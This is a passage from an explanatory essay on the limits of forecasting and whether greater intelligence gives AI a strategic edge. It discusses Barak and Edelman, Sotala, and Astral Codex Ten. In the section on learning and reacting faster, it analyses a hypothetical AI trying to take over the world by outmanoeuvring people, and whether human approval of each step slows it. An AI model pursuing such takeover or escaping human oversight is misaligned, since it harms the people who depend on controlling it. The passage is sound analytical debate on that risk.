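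The company will also get newer forecasts for that distant month as it approaches. Millner and Heyen take this into account and find that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability, even when change is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain.

This doesn't apply to decisions that nobody can revise. The American Economic Association's summary gives the example of a farmer who chooses a crop at the start of the season and can't switch when the rain fails. If the van company rents its vans by the month, it doesn't need to know whether the city will close the bridge next year, unless it is about to build a depot on the far side of the river. The model also has no equivalent of the ball falling between the flippers, where one mistake ends the game. A self-improving system needs less foresight if it can undo a bad change.

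### Planning far ahead

If forecasts lose their value as they reach further ahead, a more intelligent planner may gain little from looking far ahead. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) base an argument about AI on this in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They accept that AI will outperform people at work that someone can judge as soon as it is finished, such as a program or a bridge design, but they doubt that it will have much advantage in setting the long-term strategy of a company or country.

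Their reason is that any forecast becomes less accurate the further ahead it reaches. A sophisticated forecaster does much better than a simple rule of thumb over a few days or months, but no better beyond some horizon. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have little or no advantage, because both have the same tools for short-term work.

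They support this with the average scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
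| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the average. Chief executives of large firms score less than one standard deviation above the average. They also score lower than doctors, though they earn three times as much.

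The table is weak evidence, however. Boards may choose leaders for several qualities, and AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and something like charisma would produce the same pattern. The scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.7, as we would expect if intelligence helps people run complicated organisations. The table covers only the human range, so it can't show what a planner far above that range would achieve.

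AI Impacts also corrects the argument itself, noting that good rules of thumb for a chaotic system may be very hard to find, so reaching the ceiling can still take great skill. But extra intelligence helps less the further ahead one plans. AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman have shown that a more intelligent planner has a smaller advantage than many people assume, but not one close to zero.

A reader who commented on the essay questioned its division between short and long work, writing that science often needs long plans while many companies plan for the next quarter. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew whether it would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof.

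Barak and Edelman also argue that if an AI is rewarded only at the end of a long task during training, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, it will rarely receive a reward to learn from. With a 5% chance of a dead end at each step, only 0.6% of attempts at a 100-step task would succeed. This difficulty with training by trial and error does not depend on the limits of prediction. Developers may get around it, for example by rewarding intermediate steps or, for forecasts, by using a chain of short predictions as Arun suggests.

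### Learning and reacting faster

Benthall's critic Kaj Sotala argues in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) that AI could still go far beyond people, drawing on research into human experts. According to this research, experts rely on recognising familiar patterns and, when a situation is unfamiliar, on simulating in their heads what might happen. A firefighter planning a rescue, for example, imagines attaching a harness in different places and rejects any that would injure the person.

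Sotala cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps at a time, probably because working memory is limited. A computer could track thousands of causes and correct each one when a prediction failed. Sotala also argues that much better foresight may not require a huge increase in complexity. Superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other volunteers predicted events 100 days ahead, and some of them spent only a few hours a day forecasting.

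That comparison gives some support to Sotala's argument, but it doesn't show how much further ahead an AI could forecast. The superforecasters also benefited from teamwork, so their longer range doesn't measure what better simulation alone would add. If errors grow as they do in pinball, gaining another 200 days could be far harder than gaining the last 200.

Pattern recognition may offer more room for improvement, because predictability depends partly on the observer. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had good theories and instruments. Other subjects that seem unpredictable may contain patterns too faint for people to notice. Sotala mentions that a program can judge people's personalities from their Facebook "likes" slightly more accurately than their friends can.

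Sotala compares an AI trying to take over the world to a strong player in a game, who can't calculate a win from the first move but responds to each new position better than a weaker opponent. A pinball player similarly corrects after every bounce. Sotala doesn't expect the AI to work out one perfect plan. Even if Barak and Edelman are right about distant forecasts, an AI that is better only at short-term work, and that adapts faster, could still win a long contest. They would reply that people with AI tools could adapt just as fast. That depends on whether people slow the process down when they have to approve each step.

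### How much room is left above the best forecasters

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human competitors, so the dispute about ceilings may soon be settled for ordinary forecasting questions. In August 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gave odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters rather than level off near them.

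Even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$, where the true chance $q$ depends on what the forecaster can observe. Suppose the bridge is clear on 70% of days and nobody knows anything else. The best possible expected score is then 0.21. If a new sensor splits the days into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of a clear bridge and the other with a 50% chance, the best possible expected score falls to 0.17, because some of the apparent randomness was due to missing information.

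Daniel Reeves argues that the limit on forecasting accuracy is low. He co-wrote a 2010 study that compared prediction markets with simple statistical models. The markets' errors were only 3% smaller than the models' for sports and 6% smaller for film revenues. Perhaps the simple models had already captured nearly everything that anyone could predict.

Astral Codex Ten replies that sports leagues deliberately make their games hard to predict, for example by limiting what teams can spend on players. Geopolitical questions seem to leave more room for skilled forecasting. Professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant guess of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets.

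The post then gives three rough guesses about the ceiling, on a scale where professional forecasters score about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Each guess assumes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. Samotsvety, in the second row, is a team of exceptionally successful forecasters. The third column shows the average probability the AI would give to an event that the market puts at 50% and that does happen.

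| Earlier advance | Ceiling | Average probability for an event that happens |
|---|---|---|
| From simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| From ordinary superforecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| From human to computer chess | 85 | 62% |

An improvement in the average from 50% to 54% can come from much larger differences on individual events. If the market puts many events at 50%, a calibrated forecaster might say 64% for half of them and 36% for the rest, differing from the market by 14 points each time. Among the events that happen, 64% will be ones she rated at 64%, so her average for these events is $0.64 \times 0.64 + 0.36 \times 0.36 \approx 54\%$. To match the 62% in the last row, she would have to say about 74% or 26%.

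These figures are very uncertain. The author calls some of the calculations napkin maths and admits relying on AI for part of it. The chess comparison is the weakest, because chess has no chance events. The strength of chess engines shows that people were far from perfect play, but not how much of politics is due to chance.

### Forecasts of the far future

Some events are predictable far in advance. Astronomers can give the date of a solar eclipse a century from now, but nobody can say whether clouds will hide it. How far ahead we can predict depends on whether small, unknown causes grow or cancel out along the way.

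Sotala quotes a thought experiment about political history by Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and no one could have predicted that difference. On this view, even a superintelligence in 1880 could not have forecast the 1940s in any detail. Shorter forecasts made after a surprise may still be possible, because Sotala argues that people's reactions to an event are often easier to predict than the event itself.

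Barak and Edelman's argument implies that better AI will hardly improve forecasts beyond the horizon where forecasters rely on rules of thumb. Astral Codex Ten suggests that one exception may be whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Apart from accidents like an asteroid strike, the answer may depend mainly on facts about AI and economics that a sufficiently intelligent forecaster could work out today. If so, the question isn't chaotic even though it concerns the distant future. Nobody has yet shown which important questions about the future are like this.

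The answer affects choices between helping people soon and helping them later. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* describes the trade-off. Later benefits may be larger, but if uncertainty grows faster than the benefits do, the smaller and more certain benefit can be the better choice. A Bayesian would trust a forecast less the larger its typical error. If $V$ is the variance of the benefits she expected before seeing any forecast, and $E$ is the variance of the forecast's errors, she gives the forecast a weight of

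$$\frac{V}{V+E}.$$

Suppose that before seeing any forecasts, she expects no benefit on average from either of two projects. The first is then forecast to yield 100 units of benefit next year, with $E = V/4$, and the second to yield 500 units in 20 years, with $E = 9V$. She should expect 80 units from the first project and 50 from the second, and choose the first. If a better forecaster made the same 20-year forecast with $E = 4V$, she should expect 100 units from the second project and choose it instead.
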